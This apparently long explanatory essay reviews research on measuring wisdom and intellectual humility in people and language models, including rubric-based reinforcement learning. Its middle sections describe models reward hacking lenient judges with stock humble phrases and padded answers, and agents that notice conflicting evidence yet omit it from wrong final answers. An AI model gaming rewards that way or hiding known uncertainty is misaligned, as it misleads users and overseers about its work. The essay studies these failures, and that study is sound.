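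The behavior in the quarrels was real, but it was reported only by the person who had filled in the scale. Some of the correlation also arises because the questions overlap. Someone who says she tried hard to accommodate both sides is likely to say that she tried to solve the problem together. The correlation with retaliation is more informative because none of the scale's 21 statements is about retaliation. That correlation is −0.13, which suggests that high scorers are either slightly less likely to retaliate or slightly less likely to admit it.

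### Glück's objection and the situational reply

Judith Glück, a psychologist who has studied wisdom for over twenty years, offers herself as a counterexample. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020), she writes that if someone described a difficult problem to her, she could give an answer that raters would probably score as wise. Yet in family conflicts, useless meetings and dealings with difficult students, she sometimes yells, slams doors and curses, or would like to.

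Glück's explanation is that a stranger's problem on paper doesn't hurt. Unlike someone taking a test about an imaginary couple, a man who has just learned that his wife is cheating on him has to cope with shame and anger before he can weigh anyone's perspective. Self-examination can be painful too. To learn from a fight with her teenage daughter, Glück would have to ask how she had made it worse. That threatens her belief that she is a good mother, so it is easier to blame puberty. She accepts that humility and perspective-taking are central to wisdom, but thinks that wise behavior also requires regulating one's emotions. She argues that laboratory tasks measure a capacity for wise reasoning that a person may fail to use. When she wrote, she knew of no research that had assessed people's wisdom by putting them in difficult real situations.

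Researchers who defend the scores can reply that they never claimed to measure a fixed trait. In Grossmann's account, wise thinking varies from one situation to the next, and situations that focus people on themselves inhibit it. On this view, Glück's good answer in the laboratory and her slammed door at home both accurately show how she reasoned at the time, much as Solomon's paradox would predict, and researchers should look for the situations that encourage wise reasoning. Experiments suggest that stepping back from one's own point of view is one way to encourage it. In the 2014 infidelity experiments, taking a distanced view removed the gap between how wisely people reasoned about their own problems and about their friends'.

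The reply explains Glück's case well, and it fits the moderate retest correlation and the year-long study. But if it is right, so is most of what Glück claims. If a score describes reasoning in one situation, a high score for advice about a stranger's sister-in-law is weak evidence of how the adviser will treat her own sister-in-law. Brienza and colleagues came closer to real life by asking about people's own quarrels, a change Glück had also called for, but people still fill in the questionnaire themselves, some time after the quarrel and in a calmer mood.

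### Whether practice builds a habit

Glück suggests testing any proposed component of wisdom by asking whether increasing it would also make a person wiser. Two recent lines of research have tried to increase such components in people who knew nothing about rubrics.

*Training for Wisdom* reports two preregistered experiments with a total of 555 adults. In the first, Canadians kept a diary for a month about each day's most significant experience. Some wrote about themselves in the third person, as in "Anna was angry that nobody had asked her," and the others wrote in the first person. Afterwards, the third-person writers reasoned more wisely about difficult events with other people than they had before the diary. In the statistical analysis, a broader focus that extended beyond themselves in their entries accounted for the gain. In the second experiment, which lasted a week and included Americans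 and Canadians, third-person writers showed the same advantage over first-person writers and over a control group that received no instruction about pronouns.

The participants practiced writing from a distance, and the researchers measured other things, such as humility and attention to different viewpoints. Nobody had drilled the participants in the sentences that earn credit, so their improvement is harder to dismiss as learned phrasing than improvement from rubric training. But the experiments still measured wise reasoning, so they don't establish that Anna treated anyone better. They also don't establish that the gain would outlast the diary by months.

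Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, taught humility directly, randomly assigning 400 American adults to one of two text conversations with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In the treatment group, the model introduced three parts of intellectual humility: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and being willing to revise beliefs. Participants then applied these to given scenarios, and finally invented their own scenarios. The model asked one open question at each turn, and each of the three stages took about four minutes. The control group spent the same time discussing health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

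Both groups rated themselves on six statements before the conversation, right after it and two weeks later. On the seven-point scale, the treatment group rose by 0.26 points and the control group by 0.07, a difference of 0.19. Mahjabin and Baten report this as a standardized effect (Hedges' g) of 0.46, which is usually considered moderate. But they appear to have used the standard deviation of people's changes in humility. The difference is only about a quarter of the standard deviation of their initial scores. In the treatment group, 14.5 percent of people improved by more than measurement error could explain, against 4.5 percent of the controls. Among the roughly 87 percent of participants who completed all three surveys, the difference was still 0.19 points after two weeks (g = 0.41).

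That persistence is notable because a five-week philosophy course and a week-long summer camp had failed to produce reliable gains. But the questionnaire asks people whether they accept that their beliefs may be wrong, see value in different opinions and would change their minds when evidence conflicts. These are nearly the same three ideas the model had just taught them in twelve minutes. Participants may have become humbler, or they may have learned how a humble person describes herself and remembered it two weeks later. Comparing them with the control group can't show which happened, because the control group had no such lesson.

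Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they measured no behavior, and argue that a good behavioral test would be hard to build. Someone who stays polite in a disagreement may be humble or may just dislike conflict, and someone who looks for more information may be anxious. They point out that questionnaire scores correlate with behavior such as seeking information and acknowledging limitations. That supports the questionnaire as a measure of people who have not been coached, but this experiment could not show whether the correlation holds after coaching.

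### Scores without optimization

None of these experiments optimized people against the coding scheme. Even the coached participants had only twelve minutes of instruction. Participants had formed their habits of speech over decades for other purposes, and Brienza and colleagues paid their online volunteers the same amount regardless of their answers.

Under those conditions, people often remark on the other side's point of view because they have thought about it. The same thought could make them a little less inclined to trawl the shared waters or retaliate against a friend. That would explain why scores correlate with conduct at all, though the correlations cannot prove it. If a reward makes the remarks more common but not the thought, the remarks no longer predict conduct. A developer therefore can't assume that the correlation of 0.17 between wise reasoning and a sustainable catch holds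 for a model trained on the same criteria, and would have to measure the link between the model's markers and its choices again after training.

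## How rubric training can teach the markers without the reasoning

A developer who wants to reward humble and considerate replies needs a rule that turns a judge's decisions into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

R = [ Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

Each criterion has a weight w, and g is 1 if the judge decides that the reply has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The + sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights. The − sum covers faults, which have negative weights, and the reply earns credit for each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

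### How a formulaic reply wins

Suppose the woman who is thinking of moving her 82-year-old mother into her spare room adds that both falls happened on stairs and that the room is on the second floor. A rubric invented for this example has five criteria, each with a weight of 2: another person's viewpoint, uncertainty, change, compromise, and advice that fits the facts. The model writes four replies.

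| Reply | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her in her ground-floor flat, and split the daily visits with your brother | Compromise, fit | 0.4 | −0.58 |
| Make up a bed downstairs for the winter, and think again in spring | Change, fit | 0.4 | −0.58 |
| Keep her off the stairs, and ask her doctor about the falls, since the cause isn't clear from your letter | Uncertainty, fit | 0.4 | −0.58 |
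| I can't know everything, your brother has his own view, things may change, and you can surely meet halfway, but move her into the spare room | All except fit | 0.8 | +1.73 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method that Mahmoud and colleagues used. GRPO compares each reply with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

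The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.173, so the three sensible replies get −0.1 / 0.173 = −0.58 and the formulaic one gets 0.3 / 0.173 = +1.73. The update makes the formulaic reply more likely and the other three less likely, even though only the formulaic one would put a woman who falls on stairs at the top of two flights.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the lead makes no difference in a group like this one. The advantages would have been the same if the formulaic reply had scored 0.41 and the other three 0.40. Adding a penalty doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the developer adds the criterion "recommends something the letter rules out", with a weight of −2. The formulaic reply then scores 8/12, or 0.67, and the others score 6/12, or 0.50. The sensible replies score higher only if the penalty exceeds 4, which is twice the weight of any other criterion.

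Later training could still correct this. Once the model writes four formulaic replies to every letter, they all score 0.8, so the scores don't change the model. But if it happens to write one reply with all four markers and the right advice, that reply scores 1.0 and gets the +1.73. This works only if the rubric includes a criterion about fit and the judge notices that the advice fits the letter. Mahmoud and colleagues found problems with both judges and rubrics.

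### When the judge credits what is not there

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wanted to know how much of a rising rubric score reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric from the RubricHub collection. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt. They trained it twice in each domain, changing only the judge.

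The weaker judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs considerably more to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded replies against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. In a preliminary comparison, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were lenient, and a model can learn to exploit lenient errors in training because they are rewarded. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 19.8 percent of its decisions and wrongly withheld it in 4.4 percent.

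Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members said the reply did not meet. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger models did no better with the weak judge, since versions of Qwen with two and more than four times as many parameters also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

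The panel might simply be stricter, so the researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the judge's own reward kept rising. The paper reports this loss as 25 percent of the gain, but it is about 19 percent when calculated from the paper's scores. With the strong judge, the model reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

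Mahmoud and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to work out why the judges were wrong in 53,447 cases. The last column of the table below gives an invented example of each error, applied to the letter about the mother.

| The judge's error | Share of cases | What it might look like in wise-reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a criterion that has several | 32.9% | The criterion asks for the brother's view and his reasons, and the reply gives only his view |
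| Accepts fewer items than the criterion requires | About 3% | The criterion asks for three ways things could develop, and the reply gives one |
| Infers a statement that the reply never makes | 17.9% | "Be gentle with your brother" passes as an account of why he objects |
| Accepts a claim without the required reason or qualifier | 16.6% | "I may be wrong" passes, though the criterion asks what the adviser may be wrong about |
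| Accepts a related but different idea | About 8% | Politeness toward the brother passes as a compromise with him |
| Accepts the right topic instead of the specific point | 21.1% | "Things may change" passes as a remark about the mother's declining health |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Some leniency was deliberate, because the grading instructions for every judge required a reply to mention only one of the examples that a criterion lists after "such as". That is reasonable when the examples are ways to save electricity, but if the criterion is about "the views of others, such as the brother and the mother", a judge following the instructions would give full credit to a reply that left out the mother.

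*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder version of the problem. During rubric training, one model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation the prompt asked for, and the judge could give them high scores. When the researchers had responses regraded with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new instructions also asked the judge to quote supporting text, so part of the drop may come from stricter grading in general. A model trained for wise reasoning could take the same shortcut with a sentence like "I have weighed everyone's perspective here."

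In ordinary training runs, several weaknesses of a judge act at once and are hard to separate. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore deliberately gave their judge known biases, which let them reproduce reward hacking reliably and identify when it began. They distinguish how easily a model discovers a bias from how much it can gain by exploiting it. A bias toward stock expressions of humility would probably be easy to discover, because language models produce such expressions without special training.

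Another result from Mahmoud and colleagues supports that guess. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it contained only the question. Training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38 when the prompt omitted the rubric. So the model could already write most of what the rubric required when told to, and training had to teach it to do so unprompted.

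The researchers turned this into a diagnostic called the self-internalization gap. The model writes replies with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as training makes rubric-style replies more probable without the rubric. It closely followed the panel's marks (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run), and with the weak judge it stopped narrowing at about the time those marks peaked. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel. However, the gap measures how far a model has absorbed the rubric, and a model could absorb a wise-reasoning rubric by learning performative markers.

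### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained under the strong judge on 500 prompts, using the same panel of three frontier models to judge the answers with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't. Leaving out ties, the majority vote switched from the trained model with the rubric to the original without it on 304 of 432 prompts.

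The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions of quality.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

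These judges' instructions did ask them to rate conciseness and count false claims, so they were likely to mark down a long answer with several errors. But both are sensible criteria for medical advice, and all three models rated the trained version lower overall.

This is probably because the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. An automatic classification of 12,956 criteria found that presence-based criteria held 90.2 percent of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6 percent, with the rest unclassified. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average answer grew from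 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers contained more false statements, mostly because they contained more statements. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The model was mostly adding unnecessary facts, some of them wrong, rather than becoming less accurate about each fact.

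Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. Presence-based scores, length and errors rose together, but nobody rebalanced the rubric and trained again to see whether quality recovered. They could also do only one training run per setting, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the results.

On HealthBench, the judges without a rubric saw a much smaller drop in overall quality, 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is consistent with HealthBench's better balance, since absence-based criteria account for 22.5 percent of its weight. But the model they tested had trained on RubricHub's rubrics, and these judges saw no rubric, so HealthBench's criteria can't have affected either. The smaller drop probably has more to do with HealthBench's questions.

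*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same split and attributes it to adding up points across criteria, which lets a model that gets the main decision wrong make up the points with material nobody asked for. Given only the words "My baby has a fever," a model trained this way wrote 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had set for the case. A judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model, as in the Scale AI experiments. The formulaic reply about the spare room gets the higher score in the same way, since its four markers earn more points than its bad advice loses.

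A developer has to tell these problems apart because a better judge fixes only some of them. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics whose criteria contain loopholes from rubrics that fail to cover bad behavior that emerges during training, and proposes updating the criteria as training proceeds. The criterion "acknowledges uncertainty" has a loophole if a response can meet it by mentioning any uncertainty at all. A rubric with no criterion about the advice itself has a gap in coverage, so even a perfect judge applying it would not penalize bad advice.

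### Why wise-reasoning criteria invite the same result

A rubric copied from a wise-reasoning coding scheme would be even more one-sided than RubricHub's, because all of its criteria would be presence-based. The invented rubric for the spare-room letter had a criterion for advice that fits the facts, which Grossmann's list lacks. Without that criterion, the formulaic reply would have scored 1.0 and the three sensible replies 0.25.

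Among the medical criteria, safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor before doing anything, are the most similar to humility markers. Their success rate rose more than that of any other kind of criterion, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. Although some of the added disclaimers may have been useful to patients, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers slightly less safe than the original's. Training a model to say "I may be missing something" more often could just as easily leave its advice no wiser.

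Stock sentences also earn more credit when criteria repeat across prompts. RubricHub has about 26 criteria per medical prompt, and about half the weight belongs to specific assertions, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. No stock sentence can satisfy criteria like that across thousands of questions, and the model's success rate on them rose by only 12.5 points. A disclaimer, however, fits almost any medical question. Wise-reasoning criteria are nearly the same for every letter, so a sentence that earns credit for one family quarrel will usually earn credit for the next, and training would reinforce it each time.

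Training on wise-reasoning criteria would probably do less damage to factual accuracy than rubric training in medicine, because a sentence like "your brother may see this differently" makes hardly any claim that could be false. The more likely problems seem to be longer, less relevant replies and readers no longer being able to tell from a humble sentence whether the adviser was actually unsure. Medical judges had no reason to look for the second problem.

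More hopefully, if training makes a model discuss the brother's reasons before it gives advice, the discussion could change the advice. The reward doesn't require this, but it doesn't prevent it either.

### How well models recognize humility and perspective-taking

Rubric training would need a model that can spot the markers. In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) tested this on 347 Canadian and American adults' accounts of a conflict at work. Models including GPT-4 looked for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and search for compromise, and agreed with expert coders in more than 80 percent of cases. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, were above 0.85 out of 1. The best models did somewhat worse on humility than on the other markers.

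Short online posts proved harder. In *The Computational Anatomy of Humility*, Guo, Potnis and colleagues (2024) had two people label 350 Reddit discussions about religion using a codebook for intellectual humility and intellectual arrogance. GPT-4-turbo reached an F1 of 0.70 when it sorted posts into humble, arrogant and neutral, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.83. More elaborate prompts made little difference. For political posts, *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* reports an overall F1 of 0.74 for GPT-4.1, and 0.66 for humble posts alone. The classifier labeled about 40 percent of the humble posts neutral. These models are all old and current ones may do better, but the human labels used to score them are uncertain.

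Agreement between the human coders of the political posts varied widely by marker. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.91 for seeking new information and 0.87 for acknowledging personal beliefs. It was 0.38 for engaging respectfully with diverse perspectives, the marker closest to perspective-taking, although only 11 posts had that label. Coders can recognize a question or a first-person opinion almost by its grammar, but they have to interpret what a writer means to decide whether the writer has engaged with another view. A developer who kept only the criteria on which raters agree would therefore tend to keep the ones that a model can satisfy with phrasing.

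Absence-based criteria could balance the rubric, but they are often harder to apply. In the political posts, kappa was 0.36 for a condescending attitude and 0.22 for close-minded absolutism. The coders of the religious posts agreed better on comparable labels (0.73 and 0.66), but they dropped or merged some labels that depended on a person not doing something. One was "Avoids challenging religious customs," because a post that doesn't challenge customs isn't necessarily arrogant.

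None of the writers in these collections was trying to please the classifier, but the political study also included an experiment in which some people got feedback from one. Americans discussed abortion, climate change or immigration with chatbots on a mock social media site. For about half of the 355 participants included in the analysis, GPT-4.1 checked whether each comment was humble before it appeared. If it wasn't, the participant received suggestions for making it humble and could post the suggested version, a modified one or the original.

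The comments that these participants posted scored about 0.25 points higher than the control group's, on a scale from −1 (arrogant) to 1 (humble). Their ratings of their own humility didn't change. The researchers suggest that self-ratings may lag behind behavior, or that people don't think of how they treat bots as part of their character. But the same classifier prompted the revisions and scored the results, and it could have written some of the high-scoring sentences. The experiment therefore shows that feedback can raise the score for humble writing, but not whether anyone became more willing to reconsider an opinion.

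### The experiment that is missing

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a language model on a wise-reasoning coding scheme and then tested its decisions. The closest work, *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026), proposes a way to score how a system adjusts its decisions as a situation develops, based on psychological theories of wisdom, but it doesn't train a model on those theories' criteria. The claim that such training would produce performative markers is therefore an inference from medicine and science, where the rewards have a similar structure.

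Some evidence from another kind of training points the other way. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models on replies that express first-person reactions and then measured other behavior. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the training moved the rate of "I don't know" answers in the same direction. So teaching a model to talk in a certain way can also change what it does. But in one set of comparisons, the models that answered "I don't know" more often were also less accurate at social reasoning. The training also didn't use a wise-reasoning rubric, so these results don't settle what would happen with one.

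In a fairly simple direct experiment, a researcher could train one copy of a model on letters about personal dilemmas with a wise-reasoning rubric, and another copy on the same letters with a general reward for helpful answers. The second copy is needed because any training on such letters might change the advice. The researcher would then run the changed-fact test on both copies and the original model, using new letters and raters who don't know which model wrote each reply. The researcher should repeat each kind of training several times, since the result of a single run could be a fluke.

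If wise-reasoning training made the markers much more common but the model's advice depended no more on the relevant facts than before, the inference from medicine would hold for this domain too. If its advice depended more on those facts than advice from the copy trained for helpfulness, the rubric would have taught the model more than phrases.

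## Does stated humility change what a model does?

In experiments so far, a language model's stated humility often doesn't change what it does. Researchers compare what the model writes about the limits of its knowledge with what it answers or does next, mostly on factual questions and puzzles with answers they can check. None of these experiments involved training a model on a wise-reasoning rubric.

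The results bear on two separate claims. The first is that a model has some internal measure of how likely it is to be right that influences what it does. The second is that a sentence like "I may be wrong" reflects that measure. The first can be true without the second, since a model might decline to answer when its confidence is low and still include humble sentences in its replies for unrelated reasons.

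*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) divides metacognition, the management of one's own thinking, into monitoring, such as judging how likely one is to be right, and control, such as changing strategy or effort in response to that judgment. The survey finds that researchers disagree about whether language models have metacognition. Some studies report behavior that resembles it, while others conclude that models are still far from giving useful confidence ratings. Researchers also use the term for different things, including revising an answer after feedback, so some of the disagreement may be about definitions.

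### Agents that notice a conflict and don't mention it

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as web search, that it can use over many steps before it answers. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied what agents do when pieces of information conflict. They define epistemic humility as the willingness to recognize, act on and communicate uncertainty during a task, and they score three behaviors:

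- Identify: while working, the agent notes a specific conflict or a specific missing fact.
- Solve: after noting it, the agent makes a new tool call and goes on to finish the task, without repeating any call exactly.
- Escalate: when its final answer is wrong, the agent tells the user about the conflict.

GPT-5 judged whether agents had identified or escalated a conflict. It was instructed not to count stock phrases such as "please verify" or "I don't know." An agent had to be specific about the conflict, as in "The parish register gives 412 residents, but the census gives 438." This standard is much stricter than giving credit for any admission of limits.

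The researchers first asked each model questions without tools. They kept the questions on which it gave a wrong answer and stood by that answer when asked again, so that an agent searching the web would have a good chance of finding evidence against its own belief. The questions came from three collections of research tasks (GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp). The researchers ran five combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands with GPT-5.

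The more accurate combinations of agent and question set were less likely to admit a conflict when they were wrong. In a curve fitted across all combinations, the Escalate rate fell from about 38 percent at low accuracy to under 10 percent at high accuracy. The most striking case is Claude Code on BrowseComp, which answered 55 percent of 116 questions correctly and scored 90 out of 100 for identifying conflicts. It didn't acknowledge a conflict in any of its roughly 52 wrong answers, though the published scores imply that it had noted a specific conflict or gap while working in at least 30 of those runs.

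Agents also lost track of useful information. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the right answer were most common in the first tenth. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks are partly responsible, because a guess may be right, whereas telling the user that the matter is unresolved counts as a wrong answer.

The trend has exceptions. GPT-5 was neither accurate nor humble when the researchers gave it simple factual questions with contradictory passages. It answered 3.2 percent correctly and acknowledged the conflict in 3.3 percent of its wrong answers. Some other figures rest on very few answers. For example, Claude Code's Escalate rate of 50 percent on GAIA appears to be one wrong answer out of two. The researchers also can't separate the effect of a model from that of the software around it, because they did not test every model with every agent.

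They then asked for humility by adding a paragraph to each agent's instructions. It told the agent to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name any conflicts in the evidence, and mention any remaining uncertainty in the final answer. The agent still had to give an answer.

| Agent and question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Escalate rate before | Escalate rate after |
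|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MoNaCo | 30.1% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code, MoNaCo | 8.3% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MoNaCo | 26.9% | 25.9% | 16.7% | 44.9% |
| Nemotron 8B, MoNaCo | 30.2% | 11.1% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp | 29.4% | 23.5% | about 3% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code, BrowseComp | 55.2% | 56.0% | 0% | 3.9% |

One paragraph of instructions was enough to make GPT-5 acknowledge conflicts in most of its wrong answers on MoNaCo, but it is less clear what else changed. The judge still found almost no conflicts noted while GPT-5 was working, and no follow-up searches in the few cases it did find. This is consistent with GPT-5 adding the acknowledgment at the end to comply with the instructions. But OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full reasoning, so the judge may have had little to read. Claude Code's behavior on the same questions changed more visibly. It followed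 up 57 percent of the conflicts it noted, compared with 38 percent before, although its accuracy fell. The researchers did not test whether the differences between the runs with and without the paragraph could be due to chance.

The Escalate rate is also limited as a measure of humility because it covers only wrong answers. An agent that named a conflict in every reply would score 100 percent. Whether an acknowledgment informs the user also depends on how often it accompanies correct answers and questions without a conflict.

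### A formula learned from old books

A language model can learn humble phrases without any reward for humility. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 318 million parameters only on classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese scholars and officials until the early 20th century. The training texts included histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist sutras and poems, and the model had no further training on human preferences.

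In many of these texts, an official opens a reply to the ruler with "This foolish minister does not know," then gives a detailed and confident answer. The model picked up this habit. Chen and colleagues found expressions of ignorance or doubt in an average of 8.3 percent of its replies to familiar kinds of question and 3.5 percent of its replies to unfamiliar ones. The model therefore expressed doubt more often when it had more information to draw on. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the format of the questions, because familiar ones resemble the passages in which officials used the formula.

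The researchers call this difference suggestive and urge caution about it. The averages come from seven checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in a single training run. Because each checkpoint develops from the one before, the seven are not independent, and the reported p-value of 0.023 overstates the strength of the evidence. Counting phrases is also a crude measure, because the characters for "not know" can appear in a story about somebody else's ignorance.

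The researchers have better evidence that the model distinguished real events from invented ones. They measured perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model. Across 92 prompts of each kind, perplexity averaged 31.3 for real historical events and 74.7 for invented ones, or 2.39 times as high. It rose to 132.8 when a prompt attached an invented deed to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. As training went on, the gap between real and invented events widened on a small set of prompts, but the model continued to express doubt on about 2 to 8 percent of unfamiliar questions.

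A true statement in an unusual style can also be unexpected, so perplexity isn't the same as doubt. Still, the model contained information that could have supported a warning, and its humble phrases didn't reflect it. Models trained on other text expressed uncertainty at different rates. English GPT-2 models, trained on web pages, did so in roughly 4 percent of replies, whether or not the question was familiar, and Japanese models trained largely on Wikipedia and web text almost never did.

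Chen and colleagues conclude that language modeling alone doesn't teach a model to say when it doesn't know. That goes beyond their evidence, because the largest model they tested had 1.56 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But their small model clearly shows how a humble phrase can come from imitation.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with 404 people in which expressions like "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less inclined to agree with an AI system and more accurate. If a model used such expressions mostly on familiar questions, readers would become more skeptical of its better answers.

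### Changes of mind that change something

Models often write remarks like "Wait, let me check that again" in their reasoning before they answer. Some researchers have taken these remarks as signs of sudden insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested that idea with a rule that excludes remarks that have no effect.

Their rule counts a change of mind only if the reasoning contains both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "I misread that", and a material revision. A revision is material if the model rejects or corrects an earlier idea, switches to another method or candidate answer, or resolves a contradiction. "Maybe" and "let's be careful" don't count by themselves. GPT-4o applied the rule, with instructions to be conservative and count unclear cases as no change. Under a similar rule for humility, "I can't know everything about your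 family" would count only if the adviser then revised the plan.

The researchers used the GRPO method described earlier to train Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. Rewards depended mainly on correct answers. Only about 6.3 percent of more than a million answers contained a change of mind, and these changes did not become more common as training progressed.

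| Model and task | Answers with a change of mind | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

The difficulty of Rush Hour puzzles explains most of the gap the paper reports in the smallest model's overall accuracy, which was 2.57 percent with a change of mind and 16.44 percent without one. About 83 percent of the changes occurred in these puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. The mathematics results are more informative. Answers with a change of mind were about 8 percentage points less likely to be correct, even when compared with other answers to the same problem. Under the same comparison,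 the apparent benefit of a change of mind in crosswords was no longer distinguishable from chance.

A model probably changes course more often when its first attempt is going badly, so these results don't show that reconsidering does harm. In another experiment, the researchers had the models answer each question, then asked again with an added line telling them to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gain on crosswords was less than half a point. Only the second attempt included the added line, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of a second try.

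A sentence that helps in one setting can therefore have no effect in another. The crossword instructions told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, but few of its answers contained a change of mind that met the rule. These models are small and old, and newer ones may reconsider more effectively.

The coding rule also has weaknesses. On a set of 20 examples, GPT-4o agreed well with the majority of human labelers (a kappa of 0.79), but pairs of labelers agreed only moderately (0.42 on average). A written revision can also be for show. If a developer rewarded changes of mind, a model could learn to start with a bad idea so that it had something to correct.

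### Evidence that confidence guides action

The best evidence that models act on their own uncertainty comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each.

In the first phase, the model had to choose an answer, and the researchers measured its confidence in two ways. They took the probability it assigned to its chosen option and adjusted it using a separate set of questions, so that the probabilities matched how often the model was right. In a separate run, they also showed the model the question and its own answer and had it rate its confidence by picking one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

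In the second phase, the model got the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. The researchers then described the chance of declining with this formula:

P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β_C·C + β_D·D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's confidence from the first phase, when it couldn't decline. D describes how hard the question is, measured as the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got it right. The researchers estimated the β values from the data. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

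Suppose β₀ is 2 and β_C is −5, leaving difficulty aside. The model would then decline 73 percent of the time when its confidence was 0.2, half the time at 0.4, and 12 percent of the time at 0.8. Its effective threshold is 0.4, where it is equally likely to answer or decline.

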